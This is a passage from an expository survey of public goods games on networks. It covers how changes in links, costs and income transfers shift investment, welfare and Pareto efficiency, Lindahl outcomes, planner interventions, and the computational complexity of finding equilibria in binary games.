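If the weights are positive, all of these changes except a rise in targets reduce the total, as economists had found for groups in which everyone is linked. Negative weights can reverse the effect. Suppose persons 3 and 6 in the network of six form a weak link, so that each unit one invests replaces 0.01 units of the other's. Total investment rises from 1.60 to 1.61, because person 3 invests less and person 3's neighbours invest more. The total weighted by targets falls from 0.870 to 0.868, as Bramoullé and colleagues proved it must.

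Public supply can increase private investment. In one of Bervoets and Makihara's examples, the state gives each of six people 0.05 units of the good, and their total private investment rises from 6 to about 6.02. People in this example differ in how strongly they respond to their neighbours. If all links run both ways and are equally strong, giving everyone the same amount lowers private investment at a stable equilibrium, unless somebody starts or stops investing.

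The weights tend to be large when δ is close to the limit for a unique equilibrium, so small mistakes about who is linked to whom, or how strongly, could change the sign of these effects.

### When a cost changes how people interact

A change in cost usually affects investment only by changing the targets. If everyone has the same target and it falls by 10%, all investments fall by 10%, because every best reply shrinks in the same proportion.

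In the crime model from an earlier section, a higher cost also strengthens friends' influence on each other, because their help is worth more when crime is costlier. Bramoullé and colleagues consider six people in two separate groups of three friends. With a cost of 0.75, all six commit the same amount of crime, about 0.041 each. When harsher punishment raises the cost to 0.875, an equilibrium in which all six commit the same amount becomes unstable. In the stable equilibria, one group commits no crime and each member of the other commits about 0.042.

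Total crime falls by nearly half, from 0.246 to 0.127. Bramoullé and colleagues emphasise that the remaining criminals commit more crime than before, but the increase is only about 3%. The biggest change is in who commits crime, since identical people now behave differently.

New friendships have the opposite effect to the new links above. Friends' crimes are weaker substitutes than strangers' crimes, so each new friendship weakens the substitution. By the same proof, more friendships can raise the highest total of crime but never lower it.

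### Moving income from one person to another

In Allouch's model, people divide their income between private spending and the public good. An extra unit of income raises a person's target by the share they would spend on the good.

When everyone shares one good, a small redistribution of income among contributors doesn't change the total contributed, a result economists call neutrality. If Ravi gives Asha one unit of income, she contributes one unit more and he contributes one unit less, so both have the same private spending as before.

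On a network, the same adjustment works only if Asha's extra unit and Ravi's missing unit cancel out for everyone who can use either. Allouch shows that, under his uniqueness condition, a small transfer leaves everyone's private spending and use of the good unchanged exactly when

- it moves income only between contributors, and
- the gains and losses add up to zero in every person's neighbourhood, meaning the person and their neighbours together.

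In a line of three contributors, no transfer meets the second condition. Each end person's neighbourhood consists of themselves and the middle person, so any gain by the middle person would have to equal each end person's loss. The two losses together would then be twice the gain, so the transfer as a whole wouldn't balance.

Every small transfer within a group of contributors is neutral only if all members are linked to each other and to the same outsiders. A few close colleagues might meet this condition, but a whole village or industry rarely would.

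The total can stay the same under somewhat weaker conditions, even if individual spending changes. Allouch finds that all contributors must be linked to one another for this to hold whatever people's preferences. An earlier version of the paper also shows that when everyone contributes and spends the same constant share of extra income on the good, transfers never change the total if and only if everyone has the same number of neighbours.

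When people have different numbers of neighbours, the direction of the transfer matters. Allouch (2017), in *The cost of segregation in (social) networks*, gives an example that includes a line of three contributors with incomes of 1, who would each spend 60% of any extra income on the good. This makes δ equal to 0.4. The weights are 15/17 for each end person and 5/17 for the middle person. If each end person gives the middle person 0.1, the effects are:

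| | End persons | Middle person | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Before** | 0.53 each | 0.18 | 1.24 |
| **After** | 0.37 each | 0.42 | 1.16 |

The total falls because the middle person's extra investment leads both neighbours to cut back. Even so, the amounts the three people can use add up to more than before, since all three benefit from what the middle person provides. Allouch concludes that when a government redistributes income among contributors, the aim of raising total investment conflicts with the aim of raising people's use of the good.

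Allouch shows that if everyone in a star or complete bipartite network contributes and has the same δ, total investment falls in proportion to Σ k_i τ_i. Here k_i is person i's number of neighbours and τ_i is the income they gain, which is negative if they lose income. Transfers towards people with more neighbours therefore lower total investment.

Bervoets and Makihara extend the analysis to one-way links and to games with several equilibria. If person j gives person i an amount β, total investment changes by

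β(s_i z_i − s_j z_j),

where s_i and s_j are the shares of extra income that they spend on the good, provided that nobody starts or stops investing. In the network of six, let everyone spend half of any extra income on the good. If person 2 then gives person 3 an income of 0.02, total investment falls from 1.60 to 1.56.

Neutrality also explains why taxes on givers completely crowd out private giving in the 1986 model. Allouch notes that most studies find a much smaller reduction in giving. Limited links between people could be part of the reason, but this finding alone doesn't show that, because people may also keep giving because they find it satisfying.

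### Complements

With complements, adding a link, strengthening the interaction or raising someone's target never lowers anyone's investment. If people start at the old equilibrium and respond to the change, everyone's best reply is at least as high as before, and each increase gives the neighbours a reason to invest more. Investments therefore never fall as people adjust, and they settle at a new equilibrium if there is one.

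In the line of three with targets of 1 and δ = −0.3, the end people invest 1.59 each and the middle person 1.95. If the two end people form a link, all three invest 2.5. The middle person invests more, despite having the same links as before, because both neighbours now invest more.

A new link can also remove the equilibrium. At δ = −0.6, the three people in the line invest 5.71, 7.86 and 5.71. If the two people at the ends form a link, everyone has two neighbours. Whenever all three invest one more unit, each then wants to add another 1.2, so investments grow without end.

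## How far is equilibrium investment from the best outcome for the group?

Economists usually measure how well off a group is by its total welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs. In the benefit-minus-cost game this is

W = Σ_i [b_i(y_i) − c_i x_i],

where y_i = x_i + δS_i is the amount of the good that person i can use. If person i invests one more small unit, their own payoff changes by b_i′(y_i) − c_i, and each neighbour j gains δb_j′(y_j). At equilibrium, the first amount is zero for everyone who invests, but the neighbours' gains are still positive. Total welfare would therefore rise if any active person with neighbours invested a little more. It is highest when everyone who invests satisfies

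b_i′(y_i) + δ Σ_j g_ij b_j′(y_j) = c_i.

### The circle of four

For the four farmers around a pond, let δ = 1, b(y) = 2 ln(1 + y) and c = 1, so the target is 1. The table compares the farmers' two kinds of equilibrium with the best outcome for the group.

| Outcome | Investments | Total cost | Each farmer can use | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Equal sharing** | 1/3 each | 1.33 | 1 | 4.21 |
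| **Two opposite farmers invest** | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 (investors) or 2 (free-riders) | 5.17 |
| **Best outcome** | 5/3 each | 6.67 | 5 | 7.67 |

In the best outcome, one more unit is worth 1/3 to the farmer who invests it and 1/3 to each of two neighbours, so its total value equals its cost. The best outcome isn't an equilibrium, because a farmer who stopped investing would raise their payoff from 1.92 to 2.93.

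The specialized equilibrium costs 0.67 more than equal sharing, but it gives each of two free-riders a second unit, worth 0.81, so total welfare is 0.96 higher. The investors are worse off, with a payoff of 0.39 each against 1.05 under equal sharing, while the free-riders get 2.20 each. Bramoullé and Kranton found that specialization can benefit the group as a whole when the contributors are collectively linked to many people.

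If a second unit were worth only 0.2, for example because repeating a seed trial taught farmers little, the free-riders would gain 0.4 in total, less than the extra cost, so equal sharing would be better.

Pandit and Kulkarni generalise this comparison to other networks with δ = 1. They vary how quickly the benefit levels off above the target but keep the target itself fixed, so the equilibria stay the same.

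- **If the benefit is nearly a straight line,** a unit invested by someone with k neighbours adds about k times its cost to total welfare. Equilibria then rank by total investment weighted by each investor's number of neighbours. Pandit and Kulkarni prove that, whatever weights one uses, some specialized equilibrium has the highest weighted total.
- **If the benefit is nearly flat above the target,** extra units are worth almost nothing, so the cheapest equilibrium is best. They prove that an equilibrium in which everyone invests never costs more than a specialized one. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, equal sharing is the cheapest of all.

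In the line of four, every equilibrium has a total cost of 2, so only the benefits differ. With the logarithmic benefit, investments of 1, 0, 1, 0 give a total welfare of 4.36, and 1, 0, 0, 1 gives 3.55. The first is higher because the third person's investment reaches two neighbours and the fourth person's reaches only one. Pandit and Kulkarni show that, for any concave benefit function, the best equilibrium in this network is specialized.

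### Why a missing link can help

Bramoullé and Kranton find that a new link can leave a group worse off. This happens only because people change how much they invest in response. If everyone's investment stayed the same, the link could only raise welfare.

For example, suppose Asha and Ravi aren't linked to each other, but both are linked to the same three farmers, who have no other links. With δ = 1 and the same benefit and cost as before, the best equilibrium is for Asha and Ravi to invest 1 each, which gives a total welfare of 7.36. This equilibrium is also stable, since each free-rider has two investing neighbours.

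If Asha and Ravi become neighbours, the best equilibrium disappears, because each can use the other's unit and has no reason to keep investing 1. In the remaining equilibria, either the two of them split one unit, for a total welfare of 5.93, or the three others invest 1 each, for 6.70.

When everyone invests in equilibrium, each person has exactly their target, so total welfare depends only on the cost of investment. In that case, new links that lower total investment raise welfare. For example, when the line of four became a circle at δ = 0.4 in the last section, total investment fell by 0.36 and total welfare rose by the same amount.

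### The gap with complements

In the linear-quadratic game with complements, people also invest too little, because they ignore how their own investment raises their neighbours' returns. When links run both ways, including this benefit doubles the effect of each link, so the best investments for the group equal the equilibrium investments of a game with twice the interaction strength.

In the line of three people with targets of 1 and δ = −0.3, they invest 1.59, 1.95 and 1.59 at equilibrium. In the best outcome for the group, they invest 5.71, 7.86 and 5.71, which raises total welfare from 4.42 to 9.64.

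Golub gives a formula for the worst case. If ρ is |δ| times the network's highest eigenvalue, and ρ is below 1/2, the best total welfare is at most

(1 − ρ)² / (1 − 2ρ)

times the equilibrium total. This ratio is 1.125 at ρ = 0.25, 1.8 at ρ = 0.4 and about 3 at ρ = 0.45, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches 1/2. In the line of three the limit is 2.19, close to the actual ratio of 2.18. The proof assumes that everyone's cost rises at the same rate and that influence is the same in both directions. Golub calls these assumptions restrictive and lists relaxing them as an open problem.

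### When everyone can gain

The outcome with the highest total welfare can be very bad for one person. In a four-person star with δ = 1 and the logarithmic benefit, total welfare is highest when the centre invests 7 units and nobody else invests. Each outer person gets a payoff of 4.16, but the centre gets −2.84 and would not agree without compensation. Calculating total welfare also requires measuring everyone's payoffs in a common unit, such as money.

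An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This standard needs no common unit. Elliott and Golub (2018), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, found a way to test for it using a network of marginal benefits. They consider investments beyond what each person would choose alone, where a further unit costs the investor more than it is worth to them. The strength of the link from person j to person i is

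B_ij = (∂U_i/∂x_j) / (−∂U_i/∂x_i),

the number of units of their own investment that i would give in return for one more unit from j. In the benefit-minus-cost game, this is δg_ij b_i′(y_i)/(c_i − b_i′(y_i)). These strengths change as investments change, while the entries of G stay fixed.

Suppose all four farmers on the circle invest the same amount:

| Investment by each farmer | Value of one more unit to each user | Strength of each link | Largest eigenvalue |
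| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

An outcome in which everyone invests is Pareto efficient exactly when the largest eigenvalue of this network, ρ, is 1. The argument has three steps:

1. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result on matrices without negative entries, gives a pattern of increases d in which everyone's increase is positive and Bd = ρd. If everyone raises their investment by a small amount in these proportions, person i receives benefits worth ρd_i units of their own investment and gives up d_i. If ρ is above 1, everyone gains.
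2. If ρ is below 1, everyone gains by cutting back in the same proportions. An efficient outcome therefore has ρ = 1.
3. If ρ = 1, the theorem also gives a positive weight for each person such that the outcome meets the first-order conditions for the highest weighted sum of payoffs. Payoffs are concave, so this outcome does have the highest weighted sum. Any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the sum further, so no such change exists.

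For example, if each farmer on the circle invests 1 and they all invest 0.01 more, each loses 0.005 from their own increase, after counting its benefit to them, and gains 0.01 from their neighbours' increases.

Elliott and Golub show that if every part of the group cares what the rest do, no equilibrium in which anyone invests is Pareto efficient.

Equilibrium investment can be Pareto efficient when links run one way. If each village on a river benefits only from its own cleaning and cleaning upstream, the first village gains nothing from the others' cleaning, so any change from its equilibrium level would leave it worse off. With its choice fixed, the same holds for the second village, and so on downstream. More cleaning upstream could still raise total welfare. Everyone can gain from investing more only if benefits travel in a cycle and return to those who invest.

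In one of Elliott and Golub's examples, three players are connected by strong links, with benefits of 5, 6 and 7, but these links contain no cycle. A fourth player gives only 0.5 to each of the others and receives 0.5 from each. With the fourth player, the largest eigenvalue is about 2.17, and everyone can gain by investing more. Without the fourth player, it is zero, and no agreement to invest more could benefit all three. Inviting people to a negotiation based on the size of their contributions would therefore exclude the player who makes a mutually beneficial agreement possible.

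### Lindahl outcomes

Many outcomes are Pareto efficient. One of them, the Lindahl outcome, is based on the economist Erik Lindahl's idea that each person pays their own price for a public good. In the network version, each person pays every neighbour for each unit the neighbour invests, and is paid for their own investment. An outcome is a Lindahl outcome if there are prices at which everyone wants the same set of investments.

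Suppose each farmer on the circle of four pays each neighbour 1/3 per unit the neighbour invests. When everyone invests 5/3, one more unit from a neighbour is worth 1/3 to a farmer, which equals its price. One more unit of a farmer's own investment costs 1 and brings in 2/3 in payments from the two neighbours plus 1/3 in benefit to the farmer. No farmer therefore wants to change how much they invest or buy, and each farmer's payments equal their receipts.

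Elliott and Golub prove that the Lindahl outcomes are exactly those with

x = B(x)x,

where x measures each person's investment above the starting point of the negotiation. Each person's increase equals the sum of the others' increases, weighted by how much that person values them. This makes investments proportional to eigenvector centrality in the network of marginal benefits, a score that is high for people with strong links to others who score highly.

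People who receive a lot in a Lindahl outcome therefore invest a lot, whether or not they give much to others. In another of Elliott and Golub's examples, a team of three can admit one of three candidates, each of whom would help a different member. Members 1 and 2 both prefer the candidate who helps member 3, because the help leads member 3 to work more and member 3 is the only one whose work benefits both of the others.

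In a Lindahl outcome, nobody is worse off than at the starting point, since anyone could refuse to trade. No subgroup can do better by leaving the agreement if everyone else then returns to the starting point. Elliott and Golub describe a bargaining game in which people take turns proposing the ratios in which everyone should contribute. The only efficient outcomes of this game are Lindahl outcomes. These results require that people can commit to their investments, since each would still gain by cutting back.

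The Lindahl outcome's protection for individuals depends on starting from a situation without trade. *When Do Markets Work?* (2026) shows that when people also trade ordinary goods, the Lindahl outcome can leave some consumers worse off than the ordinary market outcome.

### Changing incentives with a limited budget

A planner who can't make people negotiate may still be able to change what they want to invest. In Galeotti and colleagues' model, the planner changes people's targets before they choose their investments. The cost is the sum of the squared changes, so splitting a change between two people costs less than making the whole change to one person's target.

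Their method breaks any change in targets into principal components, which are the patterns that belong to the eigenvalues of G. If the planner changes targets along a pattern with eigenvalue λ, equilibrium investments change along the same pattern, multiplied by 1/(1 + δλ). For two linked people, one pattern moves both targets in the same direction and the other moves them in opposite directions:

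| Change in targets | Change in investments, δ = 0.5 | Change in investments, δ = −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **+0.1 and +0.1** | +0.07 and +0.07 | +0.2 and +0.2 |
| **+0.1 and −0.1** | +0.2 and −0.2 | +0.07 and −0.07 |

With substitutes, opposite changes reinforce each other, so raising both targets partly wastes the money. With complements, the reverse holds.

In the linear-quadratic game without added externalities, total welfare is half the sum of squared investments, so the planner prefers the patterns that change investments most. Suppose both targets are 1 and the budget is 0.08. With δ = −0.5, the best plan raises both targets by 0.2, which increases total welfare from 4 to 5.76. With δ = 0.5, the best plan raises one target to 1.28 and lowers the other to 0.97, which increases total welfare from 0.44 to 0.66, compared with 0.64 if both targets were raised by 0.2.

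In larger networks, the first component gives each person a share proportional to their eigenvector centrality. In the last component, which corresponds to the lowest eigenvalue, linked people mostly move in opposite directions. Galeotti and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows, the best plan approaches the first component when investments are complements and the last when they are substitutes.

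The planner needs a larger budget for one way of dividing people to dominate when the extreme eigenvalue is closer to the next one. In one example network, the lowest two eigenvalues are −3 and −1.64, and a moderate budget is enough. In a similar-looking network they are −2.62 and −2.30, so two ways of dividing people work almost equally well, and the planner needs far more money before one of them dominates.

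The result for large budgets assumes that investments can be negative. In the two-person example with substitutes, the person whose target the planner lowers stops investing when the budget reaches about 0.31, and the formula does not apply to larger budgets.

#### Public goods need a different plan

In the snow-clearing game, where total welfare is minus the sum of squared efforts, the planner wants to reduce effort, especially where it is highest. With a large enough budget, the city clears the whole street.

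When the budget is small, total welfare depends heavily on who gets the help. Suppose two neighbours would each want 3 units of snow clearing if effort cost nothing, and each benefits from 80% of the other's effort. The city provides 0.6 units to the first and 1.4 to the second, so they add 1.05 and 0.38 themselves. Giving the first resident another 0.1 units raises total welfare by about 0.10. Giving it to the second lowers total welfare by about 0.01, because the second resident shovels less and the first, who already does most of the shoveling, does more.

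#### Uncertain or changeable links

A planner rarely knows the network exactly. Golub describes an authority that subsidises and taxes firms using imprecise estimates of how each firm's price affects demand for the others' products. Errors can make individual links unreliable, but they hardly change the patterns whose eigenvalues are much larger than the errors' combined effect. That effect grows with the square root of the number of firms. The authority can limit itself to those patterns, which are also the most worthwhile in this market because each dollar spent along them creates nearly a dollar of extra surplus.

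Planners can sometimes change the links as well as the targets. *Welfare and distributional effects of joint intervention in networks* (Kor, Liu, Zenou and Zhou, 2025) studies policies that do both. In the line of three with δ = −0.3, adding the link from the last section between the two end people raises total welfare from 4.42 to 9.38. A planner who could change only the targets would have to raise all three by about 46% to reach the same total. The link also makes the three payoffs equal, at 3.13 each instead of 1.26, 1.90 and 1.26.

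## What if each person can only invest or not invest?

Many real choices allow no amount in between. Parents vaccinate a child or they don't, and a witness reports a crime or stays silent. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games*, use both as examples of a binary game, in which every x_i is either 0 or 1. Player i's utility is

U_i = g_i(x_i + S_i) − c_i x_i.

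The neighbours' total S_i is now the number of neighbours who invest. The function g_i (unrelated to the network entries g_ij) gives the benefit from all the investments that player i can use. It never falls as the number of these investments grows, but it need not be concave.

A player who stays out gets g_i(S_i), and one who invests gets g_i(S_i + 1) − c_i. Investing is therefore a best reply when

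g_i(S_i + 1) − g_i(S_i) ≥ c_i.

The left-hand side is the extra benefit from one more investment when S_i neighbours already invest. If it equals the cost, either choice is a best reply for the player.

### Free-riding, herding or both

The numbers of investing neighbours at which a person would invest fully describe their behaviour. *Inducing Equilibria in Networked Public Goods Games through Network Structure Modification* (Kempe, Yu and Vorobeychik, 2020) shows how these numbers follow from the shape of g_i. The cost is always 1 in the table.

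| Shape of the benefit | Benefit from 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 investments | Extra benefit when 0, 1, 2 or 3 neighbours invest | The person invests when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Step** | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | no neighbour does |
| **Concave** | 0, 3, 4.5, 5.3, 5.7 | 3, 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 | at most one neighbour does |
| **Convex** | 0, 0.4, 1.2, 2.6, 4.6 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.4, 2 | at least two neighbours do |
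| **S-shaped** | 0, 0.5, 2, 3.5, 4 | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 | one or two neighbours do |

A step or concave benefit leads to free-riding, because each neighbour's investment makes a person's own investment less useful. A convex benefit leads to herding. Crime reports, for example, may do little until many people in a neighbourhood make them. With an S-shaped benefit, people invest once a few neighbours have and stop when many have.

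Kempe and colleagues also show that a person's decision to invest can depend in any way on how many neighbours invest. For example, a person with some non-decreasing benefit function invests when zero or two neighbours invest, but not when one does.

### When one investor nearby is enough

The step benefit gives the best-shot game. If one friend has a ladder, a second ladder adds nothing. *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* (Do Dinh and Hollender, 2024) sets the benefit at 1 and the cost at p, between 0 and 1. An investor gets 1 − p, and a non-investor gets 1 if a neighbour invests and 0 otherwise.

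If links run both ways, the investors in an equilibrium form a maximal independent set, as in the specialized equilibria at δ = 1. Nobody can invest part of a unit, so the equilibria in which neighbours split one unit disappear. The circle of four therefore has two equilibria instead of three.

These are pure equilibria, in which everyone makes a definite choice. In a mixed equilibrium, people may choose at random. With p = 0.5, the circle of four has a mixed equilibrium in which each person invests with a probability of about 0.29. The chance that neither of a person's neighbours invests is then one half, so investing and not investing each give an expected payoff of 0.5.

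Finding a pure equilibrium of a two-way best-shot game is easy, because one can choose investors one by one and rule out their neighbours. Finding one with at least r investors is NP-hard, as Kempe and colleagues point out. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An NP-hard problem is NP-complete if proposed solutions are also quick to check.

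### When no pure equilibrium exists

With continuous investment, an equilibrium exists because best replies change gradually. In the binary game, best replies jump between investing and not investing, and a pure equilibrium can fail to exist even with two people.

Suppose Asha wants to test a new seed only if Ravi does, because one plot would teach her too little, while Ravi wants to test it only if Asha doesn't. Yu and colleagues give benefit functions that produce these preferences. If testing costs each of them 1, Asha's benefit from 0, 1 and 2 tests could be 0.1, 1 and 2.1, and Ravi's could be 0.1, 1.2 and 2.1. The first test then adds 0.9 for Asha and 1.1 for Ravi, and the second adds 1.1 for Asha and 0.9 for Ravi.

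If neither tests, Ravi starts. Asha then joins him, so he stops, and then she stops too. The only equilibrium is mixed, and each of them tests with probability one half.

A pure-strategy equilibrium can also fail to exist when people share one benefit function and differ only in cost. In another of Yu and colleagues' examples, three people in a line have investment costs of 1, 2 and 3, in that order. Investing brings an extra benefit of 1.5 if no neighbour invests, 3.5 if one does and 0.5 if two do. The first person always invests. The third invests only if the middle person does, and the middle person invests only if the third does not, so at least one person always wants to switch.

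Even identical people may have no pure equilibrium. Gilboa (2023), in *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games*, considers people who invest only when exactly zero or two neighbours do. Nine of them form a chain of four triangles, in which each triangle shares one corner with the next. The argument takes three steps:

1. In each triangle, pick a corner that belongs to no other triangle. The person there has two neighbours, so they invest exactly when those two make the same choice.
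2. Suppose someone at a shared corner stays out. In each of their two triangles, exactly one of the other two people then invests. That gives them two investing neighbours, so they want to invest after all. All three people at shared corners must therefore invest.
3. The people between them, at the remaining corners of the two middle triangles, then invest as well. The person at the central shared corner has four investing neighbours and wants to stop.

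### Free-riders and herders

Klimm and Stahlberg (2023), in *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*, prove that free-riders alone always have a pure equilibrium when links run both ways. Suppose person i invests when fewer than h_i neighbours do, where h_i is at least 1 and can differ between people. Klimm and Stahlberg's proof amounts to finding a potential function:

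φ = Σ_i (h_i − ½)x_i − (number of links between investors).

If person i starts investing when S_i neighbours invest, φ changes by h_i − ½ − S_i. The change is positive exactly when S_i is below h_i, which is when investing is the best reply. Every switch to a best reply therefore raises φ by at least ½. Since φ can't rise forever, people who switch to best replies one at a time must reach an equilibrium. In a network of n people and m links, they need at most 6m + n switches.

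If links have different strengths, an equilibrium still exists, but φ can take such a wide range of values that this argument no longer guarantees a quick end. Klimm and Stahlberg prove that finding an equilibrium is then PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any search for a point that no single small change can improve. No known method is fast for all such searches.

A game with only herders also has a pure equilibrium. If everyone starts by investing and people drop out when they want to, each departure can only make others more likely to leave, so the process ends. Yu and colleagues use this method for identical people who invest only if at least k of their neighbours do. The people left form the network's k-core, the largest group in which everyone has at least k neighbours inside the group. With k = 2, for example, a person attached to a triangle by a single link drops out and the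 triangle stays. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to invest.

It can be hard to tell whether a pure equilibrium exists when some people are more willing to invest if their neighbours do and others are less willing. Maiti and Dey (2020), in *On Parameterized Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Game*, show that this problem is NP-complete even if everyone has exactly three neighbours and there are only two types of people. One type invests unless all three neighbours do, and the other invests if at least one neighbour does.

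### Which networks are hard

Yu and colleagues proved the first hardness result by adding one person to a best-shot game. This person is linked to everyone else and invests only if at least one but fewer than k neighbours invest.

If the newcomer invested, everyone else would free-ride, and the newcomer would then want to stop. So in equilibrium the newcomer must stay out, which they will do only if at least k others invest. No two of these investors can be linked, so a pure equilibrium exists exactly when the original network has an independent set of at least k people. Deciding whether it does is a standard NP-complete problem. If the original network is a star of four people, there is an equilibrium for k = 3, in which the three outer people invest, but none for k = 4.

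Some networks are easy even when everyone has a different benefit function and cost:

- **Everyone linked.** All investors see the same number of investing neighbours, and so do all non-investors. One can try each possible number of investors in turn and check whether enough people are willing to invest and enough are willing to stay out. If people differ only in cost, Yu and colleagues show that an equilibrium always exists.
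- **Trees, which are connected networks without cycles.** One can work inwards from the ends. For each person, one lists the choices they could make if the next person invests and if that person doesn't. At the last person, these lists show whether all the choices can fit together.

Yang and Wang (2021) extend both cases in *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games*. They give a fast method for networks that become one or more separate trees when you merge each group of people who are linked to each other and to the same outsiders. Another of their methods works for networks with a small treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. Maiti and Dey give evidence that this method's running time must grow steeply as the treewidth rises. They also find fast methods for networks that are only a few links away from being a tree or from linking everyone.

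Yang and Wang show that finding the investment choices with the highest total welfare is NP-hard, even when those choices don't have to form an equilibrium. It remains NP-hard if the network is bipartite and no two people are more than four links apart.

These results concern the worst cases, and typical networks may be easier. Yu and colleagues tested a simple method on a Facebook network of about 4,000 people, with a random mix of free-riders and herders. The method has people take turns making best replies, repeats this many times and keeps the best result. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, it found choices from which nobody could gain more than 0.02 by switching. The costs and benefits in this test were random, and real ones may have patterns that make the problem harder.

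### When everyone is identical

Yu and colleagues also claimed that the problem is hard when all players have the same benefit and cost, but Yang and Wang found a mistake in the proof and gave a new one. In their version, people are indifferent when exactly three neighbours invest and otherwise prefer not to invest. The problem is then to decide whether the network contains a group in which everyone has exactly three neighbours in the group, which is NP-hard. The new proof depends on an exact tie between cost and benefit, which would be rare in practice.

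Gilboa and Nisan (2022), in *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, assumed that nobody is ever indifferent between investing and not investing. They classified games by their best-reply pattern, which lists a person's best reply when 0, 1, 2 or more neighbours invest. If a person's best reply is not to invest when no neighbour does, nobody investing is always an equilibrium, so Gilboa and Nisan asked whether there is another one. The table includes later results on two-way networks.

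| People invest when the number of investing neighbours is | Is there an equilibrium with at least one investor? | Deciding this for a given network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at most some number | Always | Easy |
| at least some number above zero | If the network has a suitable k-core | Easy |
| even | Found by solving linear equations | Easy |
| exactly one | Depends on the network | NP-complete |
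| zero or two | Depends on the network | NP-complete |

If people invest when exactly one neighbour does, and not otherwise, the investors in any equilibrium must form separate linked pairs, and nobody else may have exactly one investing neighbour. In a line of five, everyone but the middle person can invest. Lines of three and four have no equilibrium with investors. Gilboa and Nisan show that a line has one only if its length is 2, 5, 8 and so on, and a circle only if its length is a multiple of three. In general networks, many of these constraints can overlap, which makes the problem hard.

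Gilboa completed the classification for every pattern in which people stay out once enough neighbours invest. If the pattern switches from investing to staying out only once, an equilibrium always exists. For every other pattern of this kind that includes at least one investment, the existence problem is NP-complete. The even-number pattern is easy only because it never ends. Klimm and Stahlberg show that if people follow it up to some number and stay out at all higher numbers, the problem is hard once the pattern has alternated twice. The classification remains open for other endless patterns and for games with ties.

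### One-way links

When links run one way, even the best-shot game may have no pure equilibrium, because the network may have no kernel, as with the one-way cycle of three. Papadimitriou and Peng (2021) prove in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks. Two people linked both ways represent a variable, which is true or false depending on which of them invests, and one-way chains carry this choice to other parts of the network. Each condition in the formula becomes a one-way cycle of three that can be stable only if a person outside it invests, which happens exactly when the condition holds.

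They then classify all non-decreasing benefit functions for identical players without ties. Only three kinds are easy:

- The first investment isn't worth its cost, so nobody investing is an equilibrium.
- Every further investment is worth its cost, so everyone invests.
- People invest exactly when an even number of those they depend on do.

All others are NP-complete. "Invest if at most one neighbour does", for example, is easy with two-way links and hard with one-way links.

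Mixed equilibria always exist, but Papadimitriou and Peng show that finding one is PPAD-hard in one-way best-shot games, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast method. Approximate equilibria can also be hard to find. Suppose investing costs 0.5 and nobody may use a choice that is worse than their best one by more than ε. If ε is 0.5, everyone investing is a solution, because an investor gets 0.5 and could get at most 1. But Do Dinh and Hollender prove that the problem is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 0.5, so no fast method is likely to do better than this trivial answer.

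Papadimitriou and Peng show that finding an equilibrium to high precision is also PPAD-hard when people can invest any amount, if links are one-way and δ = 1.

### Sharing with only a few neighbours

A streaming account may allow only a few users, and a driver has only so many empty seats. In the sharing model of Deligkas and colleagues, links run one way, and the difficulty of finding an equilibrium depends sharply on k, the number of people each buyer can share with:

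| | k = 1 | k = 2 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Does a pure equilibrium exist?** | NP-complete in general, but easy if everyone can reach everyone else along the links | NP-complete even if everyone can reach everyone else |
| **Finding a mixed equilibrium** | Easy | PPAD-hard |

When k = 1 and everyone can reach everyone else, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when some group with an even number of members can all reach each other using only links inside the group. The one-way cycle of three has no such group, so it has no pure equilibrium. If one of its links becomes two-way, the two people on that link form such a group, and a pure equilibrium exists.

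The method for finding mixed equilibria with k = 1 starts by fixing one possible recipient for each person. Someone who is nobody's recipient must buy, and the person they share with doesn't. Removing both people and repeating this step leaves only separate one-way cycles. If buying costs c, everyone in these cycles buys with probability 1 − c.

Limits on sharing also affect how wasteful equilibria are. Suppose Asha can share with two people, each of whom can share with two others, and the sharing limit k is 2. Asha must buy because no one can share with her, so the two people next to her don't buy, and the last four must each buy their own. That makes five buyers, but three would be enough if Asha and the two in the middle bought. Deligkas and colleagues prove that when pure equilibria exist, the worst can have up to k + 1 times as many buyers as necessary. For k = 1, the best pure equilibrium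 never has more buyers than necessary.

### Changing the links

Kempe and colleagues study a planner who wants more people to invest and can pay to add or remove individual links. For example, the planner could add links by introducing neighbours at a community meeting. The planner tries to make a desired outcome an equilibrium within a fixed budget, although other equilibria may remain.

When everyone invests, as the planner wants, each person's number of investing neighbours is their number of links. With concave, convex or S-shaped benefits, each person invests when this number lies in a certain range, so the planner must find the lowest-cost set of link changes that brings everyone into their range. Kempe and colleagues turn this into a problem of pairing up points at the lowest cost, which can be solved quickly.

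The problem is also easy if the planner wants exactly a chosen group to invest. The planner can handle links between members as before. A link from an outsider to a member affects only the outsider's choice, so the planner can deal with each outsider separately.

The problem is NP-hard if the planner wants at least a chosen group to invest, or at least r people. In both cases, the planner must also work out who else will invest. If benefit functions can take any shape, all four goals are NP-hard.

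Getting more people to invest can lower total welfare. In a best-shot game, the only way to make everyone invest is to cut every link. In the star of four with a cost of 0.5, total welfare is 2.5 when the outer people invest and the centre free-rides. Without links, all four invest and total welfare falls to 2.

### Changing how much people care

Links are often hard to change, since people choose their own contacts. Yu, Kempe and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games*, instead let a planner change how much people care about their neighbours, for example through a campaign for wearing masks. Person i's utility becomes

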